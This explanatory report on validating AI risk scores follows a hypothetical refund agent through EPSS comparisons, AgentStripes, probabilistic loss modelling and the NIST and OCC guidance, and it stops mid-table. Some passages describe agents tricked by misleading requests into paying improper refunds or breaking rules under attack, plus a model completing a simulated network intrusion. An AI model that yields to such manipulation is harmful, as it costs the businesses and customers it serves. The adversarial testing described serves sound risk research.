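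Sepsis researchers have a related problem, because a score can rise simply because doctors already suspect sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* repeated its test using only predictions from before doctors ordered blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. Using only predictions from before the first lactic acid test, an earlier sign of suspicion, lowered it to 0.75 under one definition. The equivalent test for the refund agent would use only ratings from before its managers started to worry about it.

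In a staggered roll-out, the association would choose at random which retailers see their scores in January and which in July. Until July, the second group can't act on its scores, so its incidents give a clean test of the forecasts. Comparing the two groups shows whether using the scores prevents incidents. The disadvantage is that this design needs many agents. Over half a year the rates roughly halve, to 2% and 1%, so the waiting group alone needs about 2,300 agents per tier.

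Counting near misses takes fewer resources, but it works only if staff recognise and record each improper refund they block. The association can then add the 30 prevented incidents to the 10 that occurred to get the correct total of 40.

Controlled tests require no waiting. Researchers can copy an agent into a test environment with fake money, remove its safeguards, and give it the same misleading requests as every other agent. They can include attacks that would be disastrous in real use. These tests measure how an agent responds to an attack, but not how often customers will try it. For common, low-cost failures such as small improper refunds, a staggered roll-out gives better evidence because it uses real requests. For severe failures, controlled tests are usually the only practical choice.

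### How well CVSS predicts attacks

Security researchers have spent more than a decade on a similar question, whether CVSS scores predict which software flaws attackers will exploit. CVSS only grades severity, but many organisations use it to decide what to fix first.

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared 49,599 published flaws with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. They counted a CVSS score of 6 or more as a positive test. This threshold flagged 79% of the exploited flaws, but also 56% of the others. Symantec had seen attackers use only about 3.6% of the flagged flaws, compared with 2.6% of all flaws.

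They then ran a case-control analysis, the design researchers used to link smoking with lung cancer, comparing exploited flaws with random samples of similar ones. Fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score reduced the risk of attack by only about 3%. Also considering whether attack code was public or for sale on the black market could raise the reduction to as much as 60%. This was a strong test of CVSS as a guide to patching, though it used known attacks rather than forecasts of new ones.

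### EPSS, a score tested on later attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was a direct response to this weakness. A volunteer group at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) oversees it. Its developers fit a statistical model to past attacks, publish a probability of attack for each known flaw, and check the forecasts against later attacks.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) tested the first version of EPSS on data from a later period than the one used to fit it. That version used 16 variables to forecast whether a software flaw would be exploited within a year of its publication. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 62.7% of the exploited flaws and taken 2,773 fixes. Choosing flaws by EPSS score would have achieved the same coverage with 1,091 fixes.

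Later versions of EPSS forecast attacks over the next 30 days. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) fitted the third version, which uses 1,477 variables, to data up to October 31, 2022. They made forecasts for 192,035 flaws on December 1 and compared them with that month's attacks, which involved almost 8,000 flaws. Their main measure was the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged flaws that attackers target) against recall (the share of targeted flaws that the score flags). A random order would get about 0.04 or less. CVSS got 0.051 and EPSS got 0.779.

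EPSS also outperformed simple rules for choosing which flaws to fix. Fixing only the flaws in Metasploit, a public toolkit of attack code, had a precision of 60.5% and a recall of 14.9%. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 0.36 had a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 67.8%.

Jacobs and colleagues plotted their predicted probabilities against observed frequencies, and the two matched closely. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. The score is low partly because only about 4% of the flaws were attacked, so giving every flaw a 4% chance would score 0.040.

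The test is limited because it includes flaws that attackers were already using in November, and continued attacks are probably easier to forecast than new ones. The sensors also record attempts whether or not they succeed, so EPSS predicts attempted attacks rather than losses.

The current version, the fifth, was released on June 15, 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by the model's developer, Empirical Security, reports a precision-recall result of 0.633 on data from May 4, 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4 and about 0.025 for random guessing. These figures can't be compared with version 3's 0.779 because the developers have since added new sources of attack data and the share of exploited flaws has changed.

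Even a good forecast needs retesting. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 gradually became slightly less accurate over two years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* says that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually unstated, because populations and measurements change.

### Independent tests of EPSS

Outside researchers have been more critical. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* checked 1,226 flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be exploited. Fewer than 20% had an EPSS probability above 0.5 in any monthly score before CISA listed them, and 22% had no score.

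The missing scores are a real gap, but the 0.5 threshold is an unfair test. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them. None of the 50 would have had a probability above 0.5, even though every forecast was correct. A fairer test would check whether EPSS ranks the exploited flaws above the others.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, did this by reconstructing the scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication. They left out flaws that CISA had already listed, took the top 5% under CVSS and under EPSS version 4, and counted how many CISA listed in the next 180 days:

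| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | In top 5% by CVSS | In top 5% by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

Choosing at random would catch about 2 of the 40. Ties were a serious problem for CVSS in 2025, when 3,743 flaws scored 9.8 and only 1,678 places were left for them. Even the best possible choice among them would have caught only 9, so EPSS's lead that year didn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. In early 2026, the rule could have put either score ahead, and 11 events are too few to decide between them. An AI score with three or four tiers would have even larger ties, so researchers should specify in advance how they will break them.

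Both scores also missed more than half of the later-listed flaws in each period. A security team could reasonably prefer EPSS for choosing what to examine first, but shouldn't treat a low score as proof of safety.

### What AI lacks

EPSS depends on resources that have no good equivalent for AI systems. One is a shared list that gives every known flaw a fixed identifier, including the many that nobody exploits. Public AI incident databases list failures but not the systems that never failed, and an AI agent can change under the same name when its provider updates the model.

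The second is automatic detection. Security companies run sensors around the world that recognise known attacks, so the data don't depend on journalists. An improper refund is harder to detect because someone has to compare it with the retailer's policy. The third is volume. The EPSS developers see attacks on about 12,000 different flaws a month, while the trade association expected 68 agents with incidents in a year. FIRST also archives each day's scores, so outsiders like Martinuz and Ceravolo can check the original forecasts.

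Companies could build some of this for a narrow type of system. Retailers could register their refund agents, log every refund in a common format, audit a random sample and keep the dated scores.

### AgentStripes, a proposed test

In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) published a plan for testing an AI score, but they haven't carried it out. AgentStripes gives a released version of an agent 0 to 7 stripes, with more stripes meaning stronger evidence of good engineering. Language models rate 40 capabilities, such as control over consequential actions, and fixed rules convert the ratings into a number of stripes.

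Naik and colleagues ran a first trial on 30 public agents in October 2026. They revised the rules after seeing early results, so the trial wasn't a validation study. Eighteen agents received a definite level. The other twelve did not, because the language models hadn't been given the necessary files. When Naik and colleagues changed which files the models were given, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same.

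The planned study would freeze the rules, define the population of agents without using any rated capability, and have at least two independent experts rate each agent. Other people who don't know the levels would then measure how well agents cope with broken tools and network faults, and how often they break rules under attack. The study would use real incident rates where data exist.

The plan also defines when a hypothesis fails. One hypothesis is that agents with higher scores fail less often when researchers introduce faults. The smallest correlation that would matter is 0.3 in magnitude, so this hypothesis fails if the 95% interval for the correlation lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3, or entirely on the side where higher scores go with more failures. Another hypothesis is that agents held back by the safety requirements break rules under attack at a rate at least 10 percentage points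 higher than agents with similar scores that meet the requirements.

The first hypothesis can fail only if the test includes enough agents. With 30 agents, even an observed correlation of zero would have an interval from about −0.36 to 0.36, so the result would be inconclusive. If the true correlation is zero, about 120 agents would give an 80% chance of showing that the hypothesis is false. This is far fewer than the 1,140 per tier in the retail study, because researchers can cause as many faults as they need. But passing would show only that the score predicts behaviour in tests. Also, none of the five hypotheses compares the score with a simple predictor such as autonomy alone.

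Naik and colleagues also searched the literature in October 2026. The only other agent scores they found that give credit for stronger evidence came from industry and had no peer-reviewed validation. They cite a test of CLEAR, which combines measures such as cost, accuracy and reliability. CLEAR scores had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 deployment managers' opinions of how ready agents were for use, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. The test did compare CLEAR with a simpler measure, but it checked the scores against expert opinion instead of later failures.

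## Estimating probabilities and losses instead of points

Some critics of risk scores want to replace them. Krisper, following Cox and the measurement writer Douglas Hubbard, argues that organisations should give up risk matrices and instead estimate how often an event happens in a stated period and how much loss it causes, in pounds or another unit. Estimators give each quantity as a range, a simulation combines the ranges, and managers compare the result with the losses they are prepared to accept.

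Managers can also compare such a result with a published limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. It adds that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

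### The refund agent in pounds

To turn the refund agent's score of 12 into a forecast, the retailer has to define the event and the period. Suppose the event is an episode in which a fault or a trick makes the agent pay improper refunds until staff stop it, and the period is a year. The reviewers then turn the bands behind the 12 into 90% ranges, which should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

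- Frequency: 0.22 to 0.69 episodes a year, equivalent to a 20% to 50% chance of at least one.
- Loss per episode: £200,000 to £1 million.

The retailer fits a lognormal distribution to each range, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative and are occasionally very large. It then simulates a year in four steps:

1. Draw an average frequency from the first distribution.
2. Draw the number of episodes that year, assuming that they occur independently at that frequency.
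3. Draw a loss for each episode from the second distribution.
4. Add up the losses.

Over many thousands of simulated years, the results settle at about these values:

| Loss in one year | Chance |
|---|---|
| Any loss | 33% |
| More than £500,000 | 18% |
| More than £1 million | 5% |
| More than £2 million | 0.3% |

A graph of these chances is called a loss exceedance curve. The average loss is about £210,000 a year, although two years in three have no loss. Roughly three quarters of the chance of losing more than £1 million comes from years with two or more episodes, which a single pair of ratings leaves out. *CORTEX* also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, but the one here gives results in pounds a year, which can be checked against actual losses.

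The curve also helps in choosing between safeguards that reduce the average loss equally. Halving the number of episodes and halving the loss from each one both reduce the average loss to about £105,000 a year. But halving the number of episodes leaves a 1.8% chance of losing more than £1 million, while halving the loss from each leaves only a 0.3% chance. A retailer that mainly fears a very bad year should therefore prefer the safeguard that reduces the loss from each episode.

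### Breaking an event into parts

Reviewers may find it hard to estimate the frequency of episodes directly. With Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), an established method in cybersecurity, they separately estimate how often someone attempts an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the method. If organised fraudsters target the refund agent 40 times a year and 1% of attempts succeed, the retailer should expect 0.4 episodes a year. The retailer can look for attempts in its logs and measure the success rate with simulated attacks, so less of the estimate depends on judgement.

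A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which it combines using AND and OR. Nuclear engineers first used fault trees on a large scale in a 1975 US study of reactor accidents. Suppose an episode can start with corrupted order data, which has a 20% chance of happening in a year, or with a successful trick, which has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

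An event tree works forwards from the start of an episode. Suppose the daily cap on refunds fails in 10% of episodes and the alarm that alerts staff fails in 20%. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 2% of episodes, which will probably be the most expensive ones.

But one server outage might disable both safeguards. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Suppose an outage disables both safeguards in 5% of episodes. In the other 95%, the cap fails 5.3% of the time and the alarm 15.8%, which keeps their overall failure rates at 10% and 20%. Both now fail in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 = 5.8% of episodes, nearly three times as many as before. If staff discover that the cap has failed, the network raises the probability of an outage from 5% to 50%, and the probability that the alarm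 has also failed from 20% to 58%.

These links between events are hard to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most current models of AI risk assume independence, even though an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as fraudsters changing tactics after the retailer adds a cap.

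### Asking experts, and testing them

When there are no data, modellers ask experts. Under the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the probability that the true value lies within the range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their estimates, which the organiser combines.

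Seed questions can test whether the experts' ranges are reliable. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon find out, such as how many refunds customers disputed last month. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such quantities, about 18 of the ranges should contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so an expert who scores that low is probably overconfident. The organiser can widen that expert's ranges or give them less weight. However, an expert who is well calibrated on ordinary refunds might still judge rare disasters poorly.

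In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol with nine cybersecurity experts. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't test accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert also seems to have overlooked the baseline, giving an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without AI.

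### Applications to advanced AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then estimate the probability of each step given the one before. If there is a 50% chance that a dangerous capability exists, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 2% chance that the misuse causes harm, the overall probability of harm is 0.1%.

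Assessors can base some steps on tests of the system, but estimates of how harm spreads through society usually rest on expert judgement. The method also produces a composite score, using a table to convert a likelihood level from 0 to 8 and a severity level from 1 to 6 into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after discussion, they use the highest estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk but tends to make the probabilities too high.

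Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, start from benchmark results instead. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts which tasks an AI model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The experts used this information to estimate probabilities for steps in an attack.

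The later SaferAI study with the nine experts extended this to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it calculates:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Estimators judged each probability based on the hardest benchmark task that the attackers' AI could solve, and a simulation combined the estimates. Expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

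The estimates were lower for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but this is weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. Language models supplied the estimates, and they often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average loss even if the typical loss stays the same. Murray and colleagues identify this as one cause of the decrease. The other is that the language models predicted that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers.

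The human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. For that model, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates also implied a much larger increase in total risk than the language models' did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight risk models may therefore understate the effect of AI.

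Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate harm in dollars. They start with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost. That model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 26% to 88%.

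Both studies combine data with a lot of judgement:

| Link in the chain | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without AI | Incident data and published reports, adjusted by experts | Surveys and security spending for the total; the researchers' own split between types of attack |
| What the AI can do | Benchmark results | Results of simulated attacks |
| How this changes real attacks | Nine experts for one model, language models for eight | The researchers' own estimates |
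| Damage per successful attack with AI | Experts or language models | Assumed to stay the same |
| Effect of restricting access | None, because attackers are assumed to have full access | The researchers' own estimates |

In both, the weakest link is the step from test results to real attacks, and almost no data bear on it directly.

Anterola and colleagues compare their $67.9 billion total with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. Their estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to be below $1 billion, or about 14 times too high using the lowest baseline in their interval. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm is therefore much more secure than the estimate itself. But the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while about 73% of the estimated harm comes from many small losses to low-skill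 crime such as phishing. The total also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI.

Anterola and colleagues did not calculate an expected harm for biological attacks because they found the evidence too limited. A reviewer using a five-point scale would have had to choose a number despite this.

### Testing a model of an event too rare to count

Catastrophes are too rare to validate these models, so researchers have to test the models' parts. Suppose the refund agent faces one serious attack a year, which causes a disaster only if three safeguards all fail. Showing that the yearly disaster rate is below 1 in 10,000 by counting disasters would take about 30,000 system-years without one. But if each safeguard stops 65 simulated attacks in a row, its failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ 65, or 4.6%. Multiplying the three limits gives about 1 in 10,000 after 195 tests.

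This shortcut works only if the safeguards fail independently. If an outage disables all three during 1% of attacks, the disaster rate is at least 1 in 100, and testing each safeguard separately won't reveal this. The retailer should also test them together, for example by shutting down a server they share.

Researchers can test some expert estimates with a randomised trial. They give some novice hackers access to an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group complete a step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing such results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. If experts expected AI to double the success rate but both groups succeed equally often, the experts' other estimates deserve less trust too.

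Another test is to forecast intermediate events. The retailer could forecast how many attacks the agent will face next quarter and how often the cap will fail, then compare the forecasts with its logs. This is harder for cybercrime in general because sources disagree widely about damage, and current data on attacks made without AI becomes difficult to find as attackers adopt it.

Sensitivity analysis has the same limits here as it does for scores, but it can show modellers which estimates need better evidence.

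Indicators also need retesting. The SaferAI study used Cybench when the best models solved about 55% of its tasks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected it as an indicator because models solved about 93%, which left little room to distinguish between stronger systems.

### False precision and other objections

An estimate such as a 5% chance of losing more than £1 million depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If the reviewers raised the top of the loss range from £1 million to £2 million, the chance would rise to 12%. Errors also accumulate in long chains. An attack with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds 11% of the time. If experts put each step at 88% instead, the estimate rises to 28%. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

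One answer is to report wide ranges, as Wisakanto and colleagues do with bands that cover at least a factor of ten. An ordinal score is just as uncertain but doesn't show it. A reviewer who can't tell whether losses would exceed £1 million still has to rate impact as 4 or 5, and readers see only the resulting score of 12 or 15.

Ranges are only a partial answer, though, because they include only the doubts the estimators thought to express. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and consider them more useful for setting priorities. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might produce different estimates of yearly damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which could be enough to choose that safeguard.

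Omitting unforeseen failures is a more serious problem. Fault trees suit reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Krisper concedes that quantitative methods, like scores, can miss important factors. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models in effect give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous or help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

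Some harms are also hard to measure in a common unit. Murray and colleagues convert all harm to dollars for simplicity, which would be hard to defend for discrimination or loss of privacy. Ordinal scores have the same problem whenever one impact scale covers both financial losses and violations of rights. Modellers can instead keep separate units, as Anterola and colleagues do by measuring biological attacks in casualties. The retailer could report both pounds lost and the number of customers wrongly refused, and set a limit for each. Some harms may need a prohibition instead of a limit, as with chemical weapons.

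Good estimates take a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to recruit nine, and a single model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. They reduced the work by skipping steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, since AI could raise those chances very little. Language models are much cheaper, but their estimates differed most from the experts' where the experts were least certain. The refund agent's forecast needed only two ranges and a short simulation, so a retailer could start with a simple model and add detail only where it might change a decision.

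## What NIST and US bank supervisors ask of a risk measurement

NIST (2023) published version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework, the main American guidance on AI risk, on January 26, 2023. The framework is voluntary. It lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve and leaves the choice of methods to the organisation, so the retailer could report its refund risk as a 12 or as a 5% chance of losing more than £1 million, and either could fit. More than 240 organisations contributed to the framework over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST has also matched the framework's parts to those of ISO/IEC 42001 in a crosswalk.

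### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST groups the outcomes under four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities, training and an inventory of AI systems, and supports the other three functions.
- Map covers what a system is for, whom it could affect, and how likely and how large each effect is.
- Measure covers testing systems and monitoring their risks.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, choosing a response and recording what remains.

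Likelihood and impact come up in both Map and Manage. Under item MAP 5.1, an organisation documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as experience with similar systems and public incident reports. Such evidence is often thin, and NIST's report on its 2026 incident workshop lists evidence collection as an area for future work. Under MANAGE 1.2, the organisation sets priorities based on impact, likelihood and available resources. NIST describes the risk of harm as "a function of" likelihood and impact, but doesn't specify the function or provide a scale for either quantity.

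A developer can't cite NIST's framework as authority for one particular rule for combining ratings. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which would favour scoring a system by its worst rating instead of its average. But NIST also writes that some characteristics matter more than others in a given situation and that people should use judgement to choose metrics and thresholds.

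The framework also defines residual risk in two ways. The opening chapter uses an ISO definition, the risk that remains after treatment, while MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a new safeguard halves the refund agent's average loss from £210,000 a year to £105,000. The residual risk is £105,000 a year under the first definition, but a reader could leave it out under the second because the retailer has mitigated the risk. A sum also requires a common unit. Adding the agent's score of 12 to another system's 8 gives 20, which doesn't correspond to any amount of harm.

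### Why AI risk is hard to measure

NIST writes that there is no consensus on robust, verifiable methods for measuring AI risk, and that a metric can be oversimplified, open to gaming or influenced by factors unrelated to the harm. It also warns that results may differ between the laboratory and real use, and between early and later stages of a system's life.

Several of these problems affect the refund agent. The retailer built it on another company's language model, and that company may have rated the model's risk using a different method, or assumed that the model would only answer questions. The reviewer therefore can't copy that company's rating into the retailer's risk register.

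NIST also recommends comparing an AI system with a human baseline when the system replaces human work. Suppose the retailer's staff used to pay 15 improper refunds per 10,000 requests and the agent pays 10. The agent has reduced the rate by a third, but the score of 12 would be the same if the staff had paid fewer improper refunds than the agent. A manager would need the comparison to decide whether to switch the agent off.

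According to NIST, being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean it is high or low. NIST's vulnerability database staff, however, give the maximum score of 10.0 to a flaw with no published details. A risk register could include a "not measured" entry so that readers don't mistake missing information for high risk.

The framework also doesn't set a risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. NIST calls the acceptable level "highly contextual" and tells organisations to follow the rules of their sector, or to define a reasonable tolerance where no rules exist. It says development and deployment should stop safely when a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring. For most systems, though, the organisation sets the limit, so two retailers could both follow the framework even if a score of 12 requires action at only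 one of them.

### What the Measure function covers

Measure has 22 items, none of which contains a scale, a formula or a passing score. Most are about the AI system, such as its security, privacy and fairness. The items that bear most directly on the quality of a risk measurement ask an organisation to:

- choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and document any risks that it will not or cannot measure (MEASURE 1.1)
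- regularly review and update its metrics and check whether its safeguards work (1.2)
- involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers (1.3)
- document its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1)
- evaluate how effective its metrics and testing processes are (2.13)
- consider how to track risks that current techniques can't easily measure (3.2)
- connect its measurements to the setting where people use the system, and consult experts and users (4.1)

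NIST also writes that measurement should include "associated measures of uncertainty". One item in the Map function, MAP 2.3, mentions construct validation.

Under MEASURE 2.5, the organisation should demonstrate that the AI system is valid and reliable. A reader could mistake this for a requirement on risk scores. NIST defines reliability here as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A refund agent that ran for a year without failing would be reliable in this sense, even if no two reviewers gave it the same risk score.

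None of the 22 items specifically covers whether raters agree. The closest wording is in the introduction to Measure, where NIST describes testing processes as "objective, repeatable, or scalable", so a process that is scalable but not repeatable would fit. An assessor who wants an agreement study can still justify it under MEASURE 2.13, since a metric whose results depend on who applies it is not very effective.

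NIST, following an ISO standard, defines validation as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". NIST applies this definition to AI systems, but it works equally well for a risk score, which also needs validating for each use.

### The refund agent's score under the framework

Suppose an assessor receives the reviewer's original report, which contains the ratings of 3 and 4, the UK government's definitions of those levels and the product, 12. This table compares it with the evidence that the assessor would ask for:

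| Evidence | Item | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and size of each impact, with the data behind them | MAP 5.1 | Two ratings, but no time period or data |
| Effects on people outside the company | MAP 5.1 | Nothing about customers wrongly refused |
| The retailer's risk tolerance | MAP 1.5 | Nothing; the retailer's threshold of 10 is a rule for approval, with no reasons given |
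| Risks that the retailer did not measure | MEASURE 1.1 | Nothing |
| Involvement of people who didn't develop the agent | MEASURE 1.3 | One reviewer, whose role in developing the agent is not stated |
| Test sets, metrics and tools | MEASURE 2.1 | The formula and levels, but no tests |
| Performance in conditions similar to real use | MEASURE 2.3 | Nothing |
| Remaining risk compared with the tolerance | MEASURE 2.6 | Unclear, because the 12 may or may not include safeguards |
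| Evidence that the metric works | MEASURE 1.2 and 2.13 | Nothing |
| Problems and appeals reported by customers | MEASURE 3.3 | Nothing |
| Changes in performance, from field data | MEASURE 4.3 | Nothing |
| A measure of uncertainty | Introduction to Measure | Nothing beyond the width of the bands |

The reviewer can easily fill some of these gaps by adding the time period, saying whether the ratings include the refund cap, and listing the harms left out, although stating the period may change the score. Other gaps require new data. The retailer would need to test a copy of the agent with misleading requests, have a second person rate the same cases, and audit a random sample of refunds.

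The assessor should start with the missing evidence that could change the decision. If an audit found that the agent rarely pays improper refunds and never large ones, the manager might remove the approval step. A longer description of the testing software would fill in a row of the table but wouldn't help the manager make that decision.

A risk score can be poor even when its documentation is complete. Under MEASURE 2.13, an organisation should evaluate its metrics and document the result. A retailer could satisfy that wording by recording that its scores identify the riskier of two agents only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It would then have trouble with MEASURE 1.2, which also calls for updates. An assessor therefore has to read the results, because a checklist would show only that the evaluation was completed.

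### The draft successor and the term "super intelligence"

NIST has asked for public comment on the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 of December 9, 2026, the successor to version 1.0. The illustration with its announcement names the same four functions as version 1.0, so an assessor who files evidence under those headings can probably keep doing so.

Some of the changes come from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to NIST's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Version 1.0 has a Govern category on workforce diversity, which is an obvious candidate for removal. The instruction concerns subject matter and wouldn't by itself change what NIST asks organisations to do to check a metric.

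The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean the technologies that a US statute calls "artificial intelligence", together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This definition appears in a footnote to the OCC's guidance for bank examiners, and it doesn't require a machine to be more intelligent than people. US agencies adopted the term under Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on October 2, 2026.

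An ordinary refund agent is therefore an SI system in these documents, and a company comparing old and new guidance can usually treat "AI" and "SI" as the same term. The second half of the definition adds nothing a company could inventory or rate. The change of terms is incomplete, since NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

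### Combining AI risk with other risks

A large organisation also has to compare AI risks with other risks. NIST's draft guideline SP 800-221r1 (Witte, October 2026) covers this comparison. In its announcement of the draft, NIST recommends "aggregating and normalizing risk information across domains", including cybersecurity, privacy, supply chains and super intelligence. The draft recognises several ways to quantify risk within and across these domains. Comments closed on December 7, 2026.

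Normalising means putting results from different fields on a common scale. Dividing each score by its maximum gives the scores the same range, but similar scores can still represent very different amounts of harm. Suppose the retailer's AI team scores the refund agent 12 out of 25, and its security team scores an intrusion into the warehouse network 8 out of 16. The normalised scores are 0.48 and 0.50, but the refund agent's average loss is £210,000 a year. If the intrusion has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost £300,000, its average loss is £30,000 a year.

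Because both risks are measured in pounds, the retailer can add their averages to get £240,000 a year, and this total is correct even if the risks are related. The chance of a very bad year, however, depends on how they are related. The agent causes a loss in 33% of years. If the two risks are independent, both cause losses in 3.3% of years. If every intrusion also leads to improper refunds, for example because both systems share a payment server, both cause losses in 10% of years. An enterprise risk profile that contains only averages would not show this difference.

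The OCC's position on aggregation looks like the opposite of NIST's, because its guidance for examiners does not imply "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". The OCC treats SI as something that can introduce or increase risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. It says examiners should not treat SI as a separate risk category, and banks don't have to define a separate appetite for it.

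The two positions are compatible if a bank counts each possible loss only once. Suppose the bank uses a similar agent to refund account fees and expects improper refunds to cost £210,000 a year. If it counts this as an operational loss and again in a separate total for SI, its overall estimate is £210,000 too high. It can avoid the error by recording the loss only under operational risk and labelling it as one that an AI agent could cause. Managers could still use the label to find all the losses that depend on AI.

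### How the OCC classifies AI systems

The OCC issued its guidance on November 4, 2026, with a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The guidance is for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business, such as lending, payments and customer service. Its sixteen components cover subjects such as human oversight, testing and cybersecurity, and it ends with an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, emphasises that the framework sets no enforceable standards for banks.

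According to the OCC, a bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

This example is a useful test for a composite score. The law firm lists nine factors that a bank could consider: the consequence of a decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of the system's permissions, and its links to other systems. Suppose a bank rates each from 1 to 3 and takes the average:

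| Factor | Simple payment agent | Sophisticated drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a decision | 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility (3 = hard to reverse) | 1 | 1 |
| Customer and financial impact | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 3 |
| Explainability (3 = hard to explain) | 1 | 3 |
| Provenance (3 = origin unclear) | 1 | 3 |
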